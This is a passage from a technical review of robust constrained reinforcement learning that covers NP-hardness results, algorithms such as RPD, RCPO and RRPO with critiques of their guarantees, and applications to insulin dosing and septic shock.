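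A search that starts from the second policy can't get to the first by small steps. In weather A, a drone at the south pad is safe as long as it keeps taking the second action. Taking the first action sends it back north, and it has to cross the hazard again. Raising the probability of the first action by 0.01 at the south pad adds about 0.07 to the expected cost, while the same change at the north pad lowers it by only 0.0004. Weather B swaps the pads, so any small change raises the expected cost in at least one weather. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has an expected cost of 1.94, far above that of either pure policy.

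In the two-leg drone example from the previous section, an algorithm could ignore the kernels that disagreed because they were not the worst ones. Here both kernels are tied for worst. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient steps that start at the second policy stay close to it forever if they are small enough.

### When local search still works

The same paper identifies two conditions that each rule out this kind of conflict. The first is that every policy has only one worst kernel. The second is that one of the worst kernels gives the highest expected future cost for every state and action, so a change that helps under that kernel helps under all the worst ones. If either condition holds and every state has some chance of being the starting state, any stationary point is optimal.

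Several familiar problems meet one of these conditions. A convex utility with one kernel meets the first if it is finite and well-behaved, even when the reward is uncertain. Conflicts between rewards don't cause problems under one kernel because a combination of rewards is also a reward. Robust problems with sa-rectangular or r-rectangular sets meet the second condition if they have no cost limits. The question is open for s-rectangular sets, though Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that local search works there too.

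A designer can also ensure the first condition by subtracting a penalty for kernels far from the nominal one, which makes the worst kernel unique. Chen and colleagues' two-phase algorithm uses such a penalty. The penalty is not enough when there are several cost limits, because two tied limits can have different worst kernels even if each cost has only one.

Even where local search works, the guarantee is weak because the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^{18}$. The second factor is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

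### Why the problem is NP-hard

A cleverer algorithm would not remove the difficulty in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". No known algorithm does this in polynomial time for every instance, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for 3-SAT.

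Their first construction turns a puzzle into a robust problem with one kernel per clause:

1. The kernel for a clause sends the agent from the start to that clause.
2. The agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state.
3. There it chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the clause, the agent has no further cost. If not, it pays 1 at every step forever.

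A policy depends only on the current state, so it has to give each variable the same answer in every clause. If the puzzle has a solution, a policy that follows it has a worst-case cost of zero. If there is no solution, every policy fails some clause. Randomising helps only partly, because for some clause each of the three variables gets the wrong answer at least half the time. The worst-case cost is then at least

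$$\frac{0.5\,\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 48.5, and the highest possible cost is 100. An algorithm that always came within 48 of the optimum would solve every such puzzle, so even finding a very rough approximation is NP-hard.

The second construction applies to robust constrained MDPs with sa-rectangular sets. Only the first step is uncertain, and the kernel can send the agent to any clause. Each clause has its own safety cost, defined so that the worst kernel for that cost leads to that clause. A policy meets every limit only if it satisfies every clause. The performance cost is zero throughout, so even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard.

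### What hardness means in practice

If a problem is NP-hard, no method is both fast and correct on every instance unless P equals NP. This worst-case result gives little information about how hard the problem is for a typical insulin pump or delivery drone.

The hard instances also have more limits than those applications typically do. The second construction needs one limit per clause, so the number of limits grows with the puzzle. The main glucose targets amount to three limits, and a drone may have only one, for its battery. The proof does not cover problems with a fixed number of limits, so it leaves open whether a problem with three is hard in general.

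The margins are small, too. In the second construction, a puzzle with a solution and one without differ in worst-case cost by at least

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

which is about 0.49 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a cost of 1 per unsafe step, that would be about half a percentage point of time. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that may exceed each limit by half a point. On a 4 percent limit for low glucose, a clinic might accept that, but on a 1 percent limit for severe lows it probably wouldn't.

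Memory also makes these particular puzzles easy. A policy that remembered which clause it came from could answer "true" for one clause and "false" for another, and so satisfy them all. Real controllers often have some memory, but searching over policies with memory has its own difficulties.

The result means that algorithm designers have to accept weaker guarantees. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, while that of Ma and colleagues allows an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. With a standard rectangular set, an operator can still practically check a policy against its limits before using it. But if the search finds no policy that passes, the operator can't tell whether the limits are impossible to meet or the algorithm got stuck.

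## Which algorithms handle the robust problem, and how have they performed?

Finding a near-optimal feasible policy for the robust constrained problem is NP-hard in general, and the algorithms published since 2020 guarantee less than that. Most of them repeatedly find a transition kernel that is bad for the current policy, improve the policy under that kernel, and respond if a cost exceeds its limit. An important difference is whether they use separate worst-case kernels for the reward and the cost.

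### Two heuristics from 2020

Reazul Russel, Mouhacine Benosman and Jeroen van Baar proposed robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG). *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) describes the algorithm in detail. Its uncertainty set is an L1 ball around each nominal next-state distribution. To find the worst distribution in the ball, RCPG sorts the states by estimated value and moves as much probability as the radius allows to the worst state. It then samples runs using the altered transition probabilities, takes a policy-gradient step on the reward minus the constraint cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and updates the multiplier.

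RCPG uses the worst kernel for either the reward or the cost, but not both. Under the insulin policy described earlier, a weak responder spends 1 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL and a strong responder spends 6 percent. The weak responder also has the lowest time in range. If RCPG looks for the worst reward, it therefore trains on the weak responder, finds a cost well under the 4 percent limit, and lowers the penalty on the cost. It never trains on the strong responder, for whom the policy is unsafe.

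Mankowitz and colleagues avoid this by keeping two separate estimates. Their agent always acts in the nominal simulator. At each step, several altered simulators also calculate where the same action would have led, which gives next states $s'_1,\dots,s'_N$. The learning targets for reward and cost are then

$$y_r = r + \gamma \min_i V_r(s'_i), \qquad y_c = c + \gamma \max_i V_c(s'_i)$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the current estimates of future reward and cost. The policy improves on the first estimate minus the priced second one, and the price rises whenever the worst-case cost is over the limit. This version is called R3C, for "robust return, robust constraint". In the RC version, the reward target uses the nominal next state instead.

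Mankowitz and colleagues added these targets to two existing algorithms for continuous control, D4PG and DMPO. They trained on six simulated tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each training set had three versions of the body or its joints, such as pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and each test set had nine or ten others, such as masses from 0.05 to 0.8. The averages over all tasks and test settings were:

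| Targets used in training | Return, D4PG | Excess cost, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Excess cost, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal reward and cost | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Worst reward, nominal cost | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Nominal reward, worst cost (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Worst reward and worst cost (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

R3C nearly halved the excess cost, but it did not make the policies feasible. Five of the six tasks have a limit between 0.1 and 0.115, so an average excess of 0.10 is large. The test was also hard because 39 of the 55 test settings lie outside the range of the training values, including every torso length for the walker and every shin length for the four-legged robot. The method has no worst-case guarantee, and such a guarantee would not have covered those settings anyway. In one walker task, however, the robust versions stayed so far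 below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues call the solution possibly too conservative.

They prove that the two estimates converge for a fixed policy. They don't prove that the policy improves.

### Following the true gradient

Wang and colleagues criticise both heuristics for combining a robust evaluation with an ordinary policy update. An ordinary policy gradient has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J_r = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q_r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

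where $d(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$ and $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there. For the worst-case return, both quantities should come from the worst kernel. If the values are robust but the shares of time come from the nominal environment, the result is not the gradient of anything the designer wants to improve.

Suppose a drone has a single setting for how often it flies low, whatever the weather. Flying low gains 1 unit of reward in calm air and loses 3 in a gust. Gusts occur 10 percent of the time in the simulator and up to 50 percent in the worst kernel. In the simulator, the slope of expected reward with respect to this setting is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so the drone learns to fly low more often. In the worst kernel, the slope is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$, so flying low more often reduces the worst-case reward.

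If the drone had separate settings for calm air and gusts, the wrong shares of time would change only the size of each adjustment, not its direction. The error therefore matters most when a neural network shares parameters across states, or when the gradient must balance reward against cost. Wang and colleagues stress that the worst kernel changes with the policy, but if that kernel is unique, holding it fixed still gives the correct gradient, provided that the shares of time also come from it. The objection applies most clearly to R3C, whose agent visits only the states that the nominal simulator produces.

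Their own algorithm, robust primal-dual (RPD), uses the gradients of the two worst-case values. Written with a cost and a limit, each round is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\Lambda]}\Big(\mu + \eta\,\big(\max_P J_c(\pi_\theta,P) - b\big) - \eta\,\kappa_t\,\mu\Big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \min_P J_r(\pi_\theta,P) - \mu\,\nabla_\theta \max_P J_c(\pi_\theta,P)\Big)$$

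Clipping keeps the Lagrange multiplier between 0 and $\Lambda$. The $\kappa_t$ term, which fades over time, steadies the multiplier by pulling it towards zero, as Montenegro and colleagues' penalty does.

Wang and colleagues prove that within a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, at least one round comes within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point. The policy from that round exceeds the constraint limit by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the updated Lagrange multiplier is below its cap. Their statement that the algorithm always returns a feasible policy omits this condition. A multiplier that stays at its cap may mean that the policy still violates the constraint, and raising the cap increases the number of rounds needed.

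A stationary point may be a poor policy, but it can also be the best feasible one, even when there is a duality gap. In the landing problem from the previous section, the best feasible policy tries to land with probability $8/17$. This policy, with a Lagrange multiplier of 2.43, is the only stationary point. The cost there equals the limit, and the slopes of the reward and of the cost times the multiplier cancel. But with the multiplier fixed at 2.43, neighbouring policies score higher, so an algorithm that fully optimised the policy in each round would jump away. RPD can stay there only if it updates the policy much more slowly than the multiplier.

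For contamination sets, the worst cost includes the maximum over all states, which has no slope where two states tie. Wang and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

$$\max_{s'} V_c(s') \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\ln \sum_{s'} e^{\sigma V_c(s')}$$

For the future costs of 1, 6 and 40 in the earlier glucose example, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 40.5 instead of 40. The algorithm can then learn worst-case values from nominal samples alone, because the formula accounts for the jump to the worst state.

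Wang and colleagues tested RPD on randomly generated problems, an 8-by-8 grid called Frozen Lake and a 5-by-5 taxi task, with contamination of 0.2 and 0.3. With contamination of 0.2, the worst kernel sends the agent to the worst state once every five steps on average. An ordinary primal-dual method broke the worst-case limit. RPD and a heuristic modelled on the 2020 papers both met it, and RPD earned more reward. The constrained quantity was mostly random numbers, so it did not represent safety. They also scored each policy by its estimated worst-case value rather than running it in a changed environment.

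### Large state spaces

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, extend CPO to the robust problem. CPO's update may have no solution if the current policy is already over the limit. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), splits the update in two:

1. Find the worst kernel for the reward by gradient descent on the kernel's parameters. Under that kernel, increase the expected reward advantage as far as possible while keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy within $\delta$.
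2. Find the worst kernel for the cost. Then move to the closest policy whose estimated worst-case cost is within the limit.

In a large state space, RCPO represents the kernel with a parametric formula, such as a mixture of normal distributions, so it searches only kernels that the formula can express.

Sun and colleagues describe their theory as a guarantee on reward improvement and on violations at every update. The reward theorem actually gives a negative lower bound, which means it limits how much the worst-case reward can fall and doesn't show that it rises. If the current policy is feasible, the next one can exceed the limit by at most

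$$\epsilon + \frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{3\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in finding the worst kernel, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage. $M$, which is at least 1, measures how much the time the policy spends in each state varies across the kernels in the set. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four actions and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is over 420,000, although a cost of at most 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 100. The bound would fall to 1 only if $\delta$ were below $10^{-13}$, and the policy would then hardly change.

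The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On three small tabular problems with KL uncertainty sets, Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with PCPO, a non-robust projection method, and with robust value iteration, which ignores the limit. In a gambling problem, only RCPO met the limit throughout training, and its reward was close to that of robust value iteration. Only RCPO met the limit on Frozen Lake as well. All three methods met it in the third problem, a chain of states, so that problem shows little about safety. Sun and colleagues also trained neural-network policies on Point Gather, a simulated collecting task, with Gaussian noise added to the environment. RCPO earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO, and its trained policy met the limit.

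### Training an adversary

An abrupt switch to the worst kernel can make learning unstable. If RCPG overestimates how bad one state is, the altered kernel sends the agent there from everywhere, and the next estimate may pick a different state. Bossens replaces the sorting step with a second neural network, the adversary, which outputs the next-state probabilities. It starts at the nominal kernel and gradually learns to lower the policy's score, using the gradient

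$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\,V(s_{t+1})\,\nabla \log P_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $V$ is the expected future reward minus the priced cost. A further penalty keeps the adversary close to the L1 ball. Bossens proves that these formulas are the correct gradients of the combined score, but not that training converges.

The adversary uses one kernel for reward and cost together, which can hide a violation. In the insulin example, the combined score is $0.60 - 0.01\mu$ for the weak responder and $0.76 - 0.06\mu$ for the strong one. The weak responder scores lower when the multiplier $\mu$ is below 3.2, so the adversary would choose that patient. The cost would then appear to be within the limit, and $\mu$ would fall to zero while the strong responder remained over the limit.

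Bossens tested the method in a stock-keeping problem and on two 5-by-5 grids with hazardous cells. The study was part of a project on drones at construction sites, but the tests don't model a drone. After training, Bossens changed the customer demand, the chance that a move succeeds, or where the agent lands. The scores below are returns minus 500 times the excess cost, averaged over 20 training runs:

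| Test | Adversary | Worst combined score, by sorting | Worst reward, by sorting | Worst cost, by sorting | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-keeping, new demand | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| First grid, moves fail | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| First grid, random displacement | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Second grid, moves fail | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
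| Second grid, harmful displacement | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

The adversary ranked first or second in every row, but in the stock-keeping problem it did far worse than the simpler sorting method with the same combined score. On the first grid, the non-robust method beat every sorting version. The version that guarded against the worst cost scored exactly −200 when moves could fail, because it avoided the hazards and never reached the goal. A policy like that can meet a cost limit without being useful, so a safety test should always report the reward as well.

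### Mirror descent

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the single shared kernel but change both updates to *mirror descent*. In its simplest form, this multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its expected cost:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a|s)\; e^{-\eta\,Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the expected future performance cost plus the weighted safety costs. If two actions are equally likely, their $Q$ values differ by 1 and $\eta = 0.5$, the update raises the probability of the lower-cost action from 50 to 62 percent. The full algorithm adds a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. A corresponding update moves the kernel towards higher combined cost within the uncertainty set, and the algorithm adjusts the safety weights using the safety costs under that kernel.

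Bossens and Nitanda state that, given exact gradients, the error in the combined score shrinks as $1/T$. One step of their proof seems too weak to support this. For each policy the algorithm reaches, they posit an ordinary gradient-descent run under the latest kernel that ends at the same policy after the same number of steps, and they apply the known rate for such runs. But every policy, however bad, is the end of some such run, and that rate contains a constant that depends on where the run began. They treat this constant as fixed.

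When the algorithm has to estimate values from samples, the stated rate is $1/T^{1/3}$ for $T$ samples. The analysis allows the search for the worst kernel to stop with a small error, but assumes that the search uses exact values and gradients. The theorem also requires a very small uncertainty set. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one limit and four actions, the set's L1 radius would be about four billionths, up to an unspecified constant. A larger set would increase one term of the bound.

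The more basic difficulty is that the guarantee limits only the average safety cost over all rounds, with each round's cost measured under that round's kernel. In the landing problem, a run that alternated between never trying to land and always trying would have an average cost equal to the limit, as with the coin flip. It would therefore satisfy the guarantee even though half its policies were infeasible.

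Bossens and Nitanda also say that Slater's condition implies zero duality gap, but the landing problem is a counterexample. In that problem, reward and cost are equal under any shared kernel. The lowest dual value is $17/9$, at a multiplier of 1, and the best feasible reward is 1.7. The gap is therefore about 0.19, seven times as large as with separate kernels.

Their first test was a pole-balancing task with a limit on the cart's average speed. They distorted the motion in 16 directions at 11 levels and again subtracted a penalty for excess cost from the score. After 20,000 training steps, robust mirror descent averaged 34.3, and its lowest score in any test environment was 25.3. Without robust training, the average was slightly higher, at 35.5, but the lowest score was 8.6. A robust version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, averaged −39.4. With ten times as much training,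 robust mirror descent's average rose to 37.3, but its lowest score fell to 12.3.

In a stock-keeping task, none of the methods met the limit. Robust training scored higher early on but had no lasting advantage. After 16,000 steps, the best robust version scored −838 and the non-robust version scored −942. After 400,000 steps, both scored −838.

### Repairing limits without prices

Ma and colleagues do without prices altogether. Their rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO) adapts CRPO, which improves the reward when all limits hold and otherwise repairs a limit that is broken. RRPO uses worst-case values and adds a target for the reward:

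1. If a worst-case cost is over its limit by more than a tolerance $\delta$, take a step to reduce that cost.
2. If the costs are acceptable but the worst-case reward is more than $\delta$ below the target, take a step to increase the reward.
3. If the costs and the reward are all acceptable, record the policy and set the target to its reward.

Each RRPO step updates the action probabilities multiplicatively, as in mirror descent. Only one worst-case value matters at a time, so RRPO never has to combine two kernels. It returns a recorded policy with a high reward, whereas CRPO picks one of its recorded policies at random.

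The third step of the pseudocode, as printed, leaves the policy unchanged. The reward then equals the new target, so every later round repeats this step and learning stops. A working version has to update the policy to increase the reward at that point, as CRPO does, or set the target somewhat higher than the current reward.

If $c$ is the largest total variation distance between any two kernels in the uncertainty set, for any state and action, Ma and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds both the loss of reward and the excess cost are at most

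$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right) + O(c)$$

More training shrinks only the first term. An earlier version of the paper left out the second term, and Ma and colleagues corrected the omission after a public review discussion. They acknowledge that a policy trained only on the nominal model, for instance with plain CRPO, should have an error of the same order in $c$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that robust training helps. It also assumes that under the worst kernel every policy visits every state for at least some minimum share of the time. For the earlier insulin controller, that minimum could be no more than 1 in 192,000.

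Experiments by Ma and colleagues provide evidence that robust training helps. They compared RRPO, a robust algorithm, with CRPO, which is not robust. In one experiment, the agent crossed a 4-by-6 grid where a short path runs past obstacles and a longer one avoids them. Every move succeeded in training, but the agent sometimes slipped in the test. CRPO learned the short path and RRPO learned the longer, safer one. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, they set a cost for exceeding a certain speed and raised gravity by 20 percent in the test. RRPO's cost was much lower than CRPO's.

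They also compared robust methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on energy use. A robust policy gradient method that ignored the limit had the highest return but used too much energy. RRPO stayed within the limit and had a higher return than a robust primal-dual method. RRPO's returns also varied less than those of a robust version of CRPO, partly because CRPO chooses its final policy at random.

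### How much data do they need?

The theorems imply that data requirements grow at very different rates as the target error shrinks. RRPO needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, each with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so halving the part of its error that depends on training takes 16 times as much data. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data for sample-based mirror descent. For RPD, multiplying the $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds by the roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples per evaluation gives a factor of 256. The errors aren't comparable, though, because RPD's is the size of a gradient, mirror descent's is an average over rounds, and RRPO's leaves out the term in $c$.

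All of these counts assume that the designer already has an uncertainty set. Building one from data can take far more. Bossens sets the L1 radius for each state-action pair from the number of times $n$ that the data include it:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^{S} S A}{\delta}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. For a 5-by-5 grid with four actions and 90 percent confidence, the radius is 0.70 after 100 visits and 0.07 after 10,000. Two distributions can never be more than 2 apart, so with 12 visits or fewer the set still allows every possible outcome.

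For the insulin controller with 192,000 states and 10 doses, the set excludes nothing until each state-dose pair has been visited about 66,500 times. At one step every five minutes, that would take 1.2 million patient-years. A simulator can produce the steps much faster, but they could only be used to estimate the simulator's own probabilities. With so many states, a designer has to assume some structure, for example that a patient differs from the model only in insulin sensitivity and a few other parameters.

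None of these methods is guaranteed to stay safe while learning in the real environment. Bossens describes an earlier algorithm with that guarantee, Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape. It makes worst-case assumptions about rarely visited states, stays within the cost budget throughout training and finds a near-optimal policy for the real environment in polynomial time. It does not solve the robust problem, because it seeks a policy for a single true transition kernel. Bossens also notes that staying safe during exploration makes training much more demanding.

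### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the theory promises | Does it promise a feasible policy? | Why NP-hardness doesn't rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPG | Nothing for the original; a local optimum for a later variant | No | It doesn't promise a near-optimal policy |
| R3C and RC | Correct evaluation of a fixed policy | No | Evaluation is tractable for rectangular sets |
| RPD | A stationary point | Yes, nearly, if the price stays below its ceiling | A stationary point need not be near-optimal |
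| RCPO | Limits on the loss of reward and excess cost per update | Only within a bound that is far too wide at $\gamma = 0.99$ | It doesn't promise a near-optimal policy |
| Adversarial RCPG | Correct gradients | No | It doesn't promise convergence |
| Robust mirror descent | A near-optimal combined score under a shared kernel | No, only an average over rounds | At fixed prices it solves an easier problem without limits |
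| RRPO | A near-optimal policy, with an error that grows with the uncertainty set | Only within an error that also grows with the set | The error can be large on the hard problems |

The last row holds because the first step in the hard problems can lead to any clause of a logic puzzle, so two kernels in the set can differ completely and $c$ is 1, its largest possible value. RPD and RRPO have the most relevant guarantees for someone choosing a method, since both limit the worst-case cost of a single policy.

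On a grid with a few dozen states, a researcher can calculate a policy's exact worst-case cost instead of relying on the learning algorithm's estimate. Grid experiments also show that training on the nominal model can produce an unsafe policy, and that a robust method can find a longer but safer route. Experiments with simulated robots show that similar updates can work with neural networks and continuous movement, although the worst-case cost can't be calculated exactly in that setting.

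Neither kind of test is much help in deciding which method is best. Three of the papers use a version of Frozen Lake, but their scores aren't comparable because they use different uncertainty sets (a contamination set, a KL set and a ball in the 2-norm). Several report their results only as curves. The number of training runs is often small too. Mankowitz and colleagues averaged over five, as did Sun and colleagues on the tabular problems. Even if all five runs of a method gave feasible policies, its true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

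The perturbations are also much simpler than those in a clinic or outdoors. Most tests change one or two known quantities, such as gravity or the length of a leg, and keep them fixed for the whole episode. In a single day, illness and exercise can change a patient's response to insulin, and a badly placed sensor can distort the glucose readings. None of the six papers tests its algorithm on a simulated patient or a drone.

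## What has been shown in healthcare?

Researchers have tested constrained policies for treatment mainly on simulated patients. Two studies described below involve real patients, one on insulin for type 2 diabetes and one on a drug for septic shock, but neither uses the constrained or robust methods of the earlier sections. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the evidence for a treatment policy into six rungs: defining the decision problem, checking that the records can answer it, estimating the policy's value, stress-testing it, trying it prospectively, and monitoring it after launch. The review is selective rather than systematic. Its main finding is that most work on treatment stops at estimates from old records.

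### Turning clinical hazards into costs and sets

Septic shock is a reaction to infection in which blood pressure falls so low that organs get too little blood. Doctors raise the pressure with norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) examined three possible harms of vasopressin in 155 patients at one hospital: loss of blood flow to the fingers or toes, loss of blood flow to the gut, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. About 32 percent had at least one. A designer could assign a cost of 1 to a patient's first such event, so that the constraint limits the share of patients who have one.

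Choosing that limit is harder than choosing one for glucose, because shock itself can cause atrial fibrillation. Suppose 20 percent of patients would have one of these events under any treatment. A limit of 10 percent would then be infeasible, and a limit of 21 percent would leave almost no margin for Slater's condition, so the Lagrange multiplier could be very large.

Some hazards should be ruled out entirely rather than modelled as costs. If a patient must never receive a certain drug, the designer can remove the action of giving it from the states where it is forbidden. Zhao warns against using a large negative reward instead, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

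The other difficulties of treatment concern the transition kernel:

| Difficulty | Translation | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors can't try harmful doses to see what happens | Learn from records or a simulator | Nobody can measure the new policy's cost before someone uses it |
| Records contain only what past doctors chose | A wider uncertainty set for rarely used treatments | For an untried treatment the set allows every outcome |
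| Doctors acted on things the record leaves out | A set widened to allow for hidden causes | The records can't supply the extra width |
| New patients differ from past ones | A set of plausible patients | It gives no guarantee for patients outside the set |

With an uncertainty set based on counts, a robust policy will usually avoid treatments that past doctors rarely chose. This is prudent, but it means the policy can't be used to find treatments that those doctors were wrong to avoid.

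Hidden causes are the most serious problem in the table, because more data doesn't help. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half are severely ill in a way that only their doctors could see. A drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points for everyone, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 patients, 15 die | 400 patients, 80 die |
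| Severely ill | 400 patients, 220 die | 100 patients, 60 die |
| All, as recorded | 500 patients, 47% die | 500 patients, 28% die |

In the records, the drug appears to raise mortality by 19 points. If every patient received it, 35 percent would die, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent interval of 41 to 53 percent for the treated group. An uncertainty set built from these records therefore excludes the true figure, and adding more patients would shrink the interval around 47 percent. Statisticians call this bias *confounding by indication*, because the reason for treatment also affects the outcome.

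Differences between patients are easier to express, for example as a range of insulin sensitivities. Zhao advises basing the range on changes that clinicians have observed or consider plausible, since a worst case that omits the real change is falsely reassuring.

### Insulin dosing in simulated patients

The test by Kwon and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows what happens when a method has limits but no uncertainty set. The eight algorithms' policies, each trained on one simulated patient, had to treat nine others for seven simulated days. The safety requirements were more than 80 percent of the time in the healthy range and a risk index below 5. The index scores each reading by

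$$10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\big]^2$$

and averages the scores, so it is a linear cost. A reading of 50 mg/dL scores about 22, the same as a reading of 250.

Under CPO, the training patients were in range 87 percent of the time and new patients 77 percent, and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. Six of the other algorithms also did worse on new patients, keeping them in range 74 to 78 percent of the time with a risk index of 5.9 to 6.6. The eighth, PCPO, kept each group in range less than 40 percent of the time. The failures are measured against Kwon and colleagues' own requirements. On average, the seven better policies still met the clinical goal of 70 percent in range on new patients.

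The limit in training applied to a cost that combined predicted glucose risk with penalties for intervening too often or exceeding daily caps, rather than to a clinical target. Kwon and colleagues checked that this cost rises with the risk index, but a policy can meet such a limit and still leave a patient with too much hypoglycemia.

Their remedy is a *shield*, a program that checks the policy's choices during use:

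1. If glucose is below 60, the shield blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates.
2. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs them with possible meals, and predicts the patient's glucose after each pair. It makes the policy less likely to choose a pair if the prediction falls below 80 or rises too high.
3. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the policy alone.

The predictions combine several learned glucose models, weighted to fit the patient's recent readings. The shield therefore adapts to the patient instead of planning for the worst-case patient. In simulated data, the two-hour forecasts had an average error of 2.8 mg/dL.

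For type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points, to 95 percent. For type 1, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 8, depending on the algorithm. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, which is roughly the average for the six stronger algorithms; the average for all eight is 4.5. For type 2 without a pump, the shield raised time in range for every algorithm but made glucose more variable for three of them. A simpler shield with fixed rules often worsened glucose control, because large insulin corrections caused lows, which triggered meals that caused new highs.

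Kwon and colleagues also prove a safety bound. If, for any action, the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high with probability at most $\alpha$, they conclude that an action the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above with probability at least $1-\alpha$. However, the bound only limits the probability that the shield permits a dose *and* the dose causes a low. The share of permitted doses that cause a low can be much higher than $\alpha$. For example, suppose a dose always causes a low and $\alpha$ is 5 percent. The shield may permit the dose on the 5 percent of occasions when the forecast is too high, and the patient goes low on all of them.

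The working version also departs from the theorem. It discourages risky doses but doesn't forbid them, and it switches off the forecast between 60 and 80, which covers most of the range where a patient is already low or about to be. Kwon and colleagues switched it off there because small errors near the boundary led to repeated, unnecessary carbohydrates. They add that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

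The comparison covers only the eight constrained algorithms and the rule-based shield. It does not include a robust constrained policy trained on a range of simulated patients, which would be the natural alternative to the shield.

*Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a prospective trial of a dosing system in 16 patients. The developers trained the system using a learned model of the patient and a reward for good glucose control, but did not formulate the problem as a constrained MDP. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no comparison group, so closer attention from staff may explain part of the fall. Because the trial was so small, the true risk of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as 17 percent per patient, at 95 percent confidence.

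### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Hospitals need some evidence about a policy before they try it on anyone. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a candidate policy would perform using records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The most direct method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the candidate would have done:

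1. Estimate $\pi_b(a|s)$, the probability that past doctors chose each action in each state.
2. For each patient, divide the candidate's probability of every recorded action by the doctors' probability, and multiply the ratios:
$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$
3. Average the patients' outcomes $G_i$ using these weights:
$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose 1,000 patients each had three dosing decisions. Doctors chose the high dose 20 percent of the time, and the candidate policy would choose it 90 percent of the time. Each high dose multiplies a patient's importance weight by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, and each low dose multiplies it by $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$.

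| High doses received | Patients | Weight of each | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 384 | 0.07 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 96 | 2.53 | 24.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 91.1 | 72.9% |

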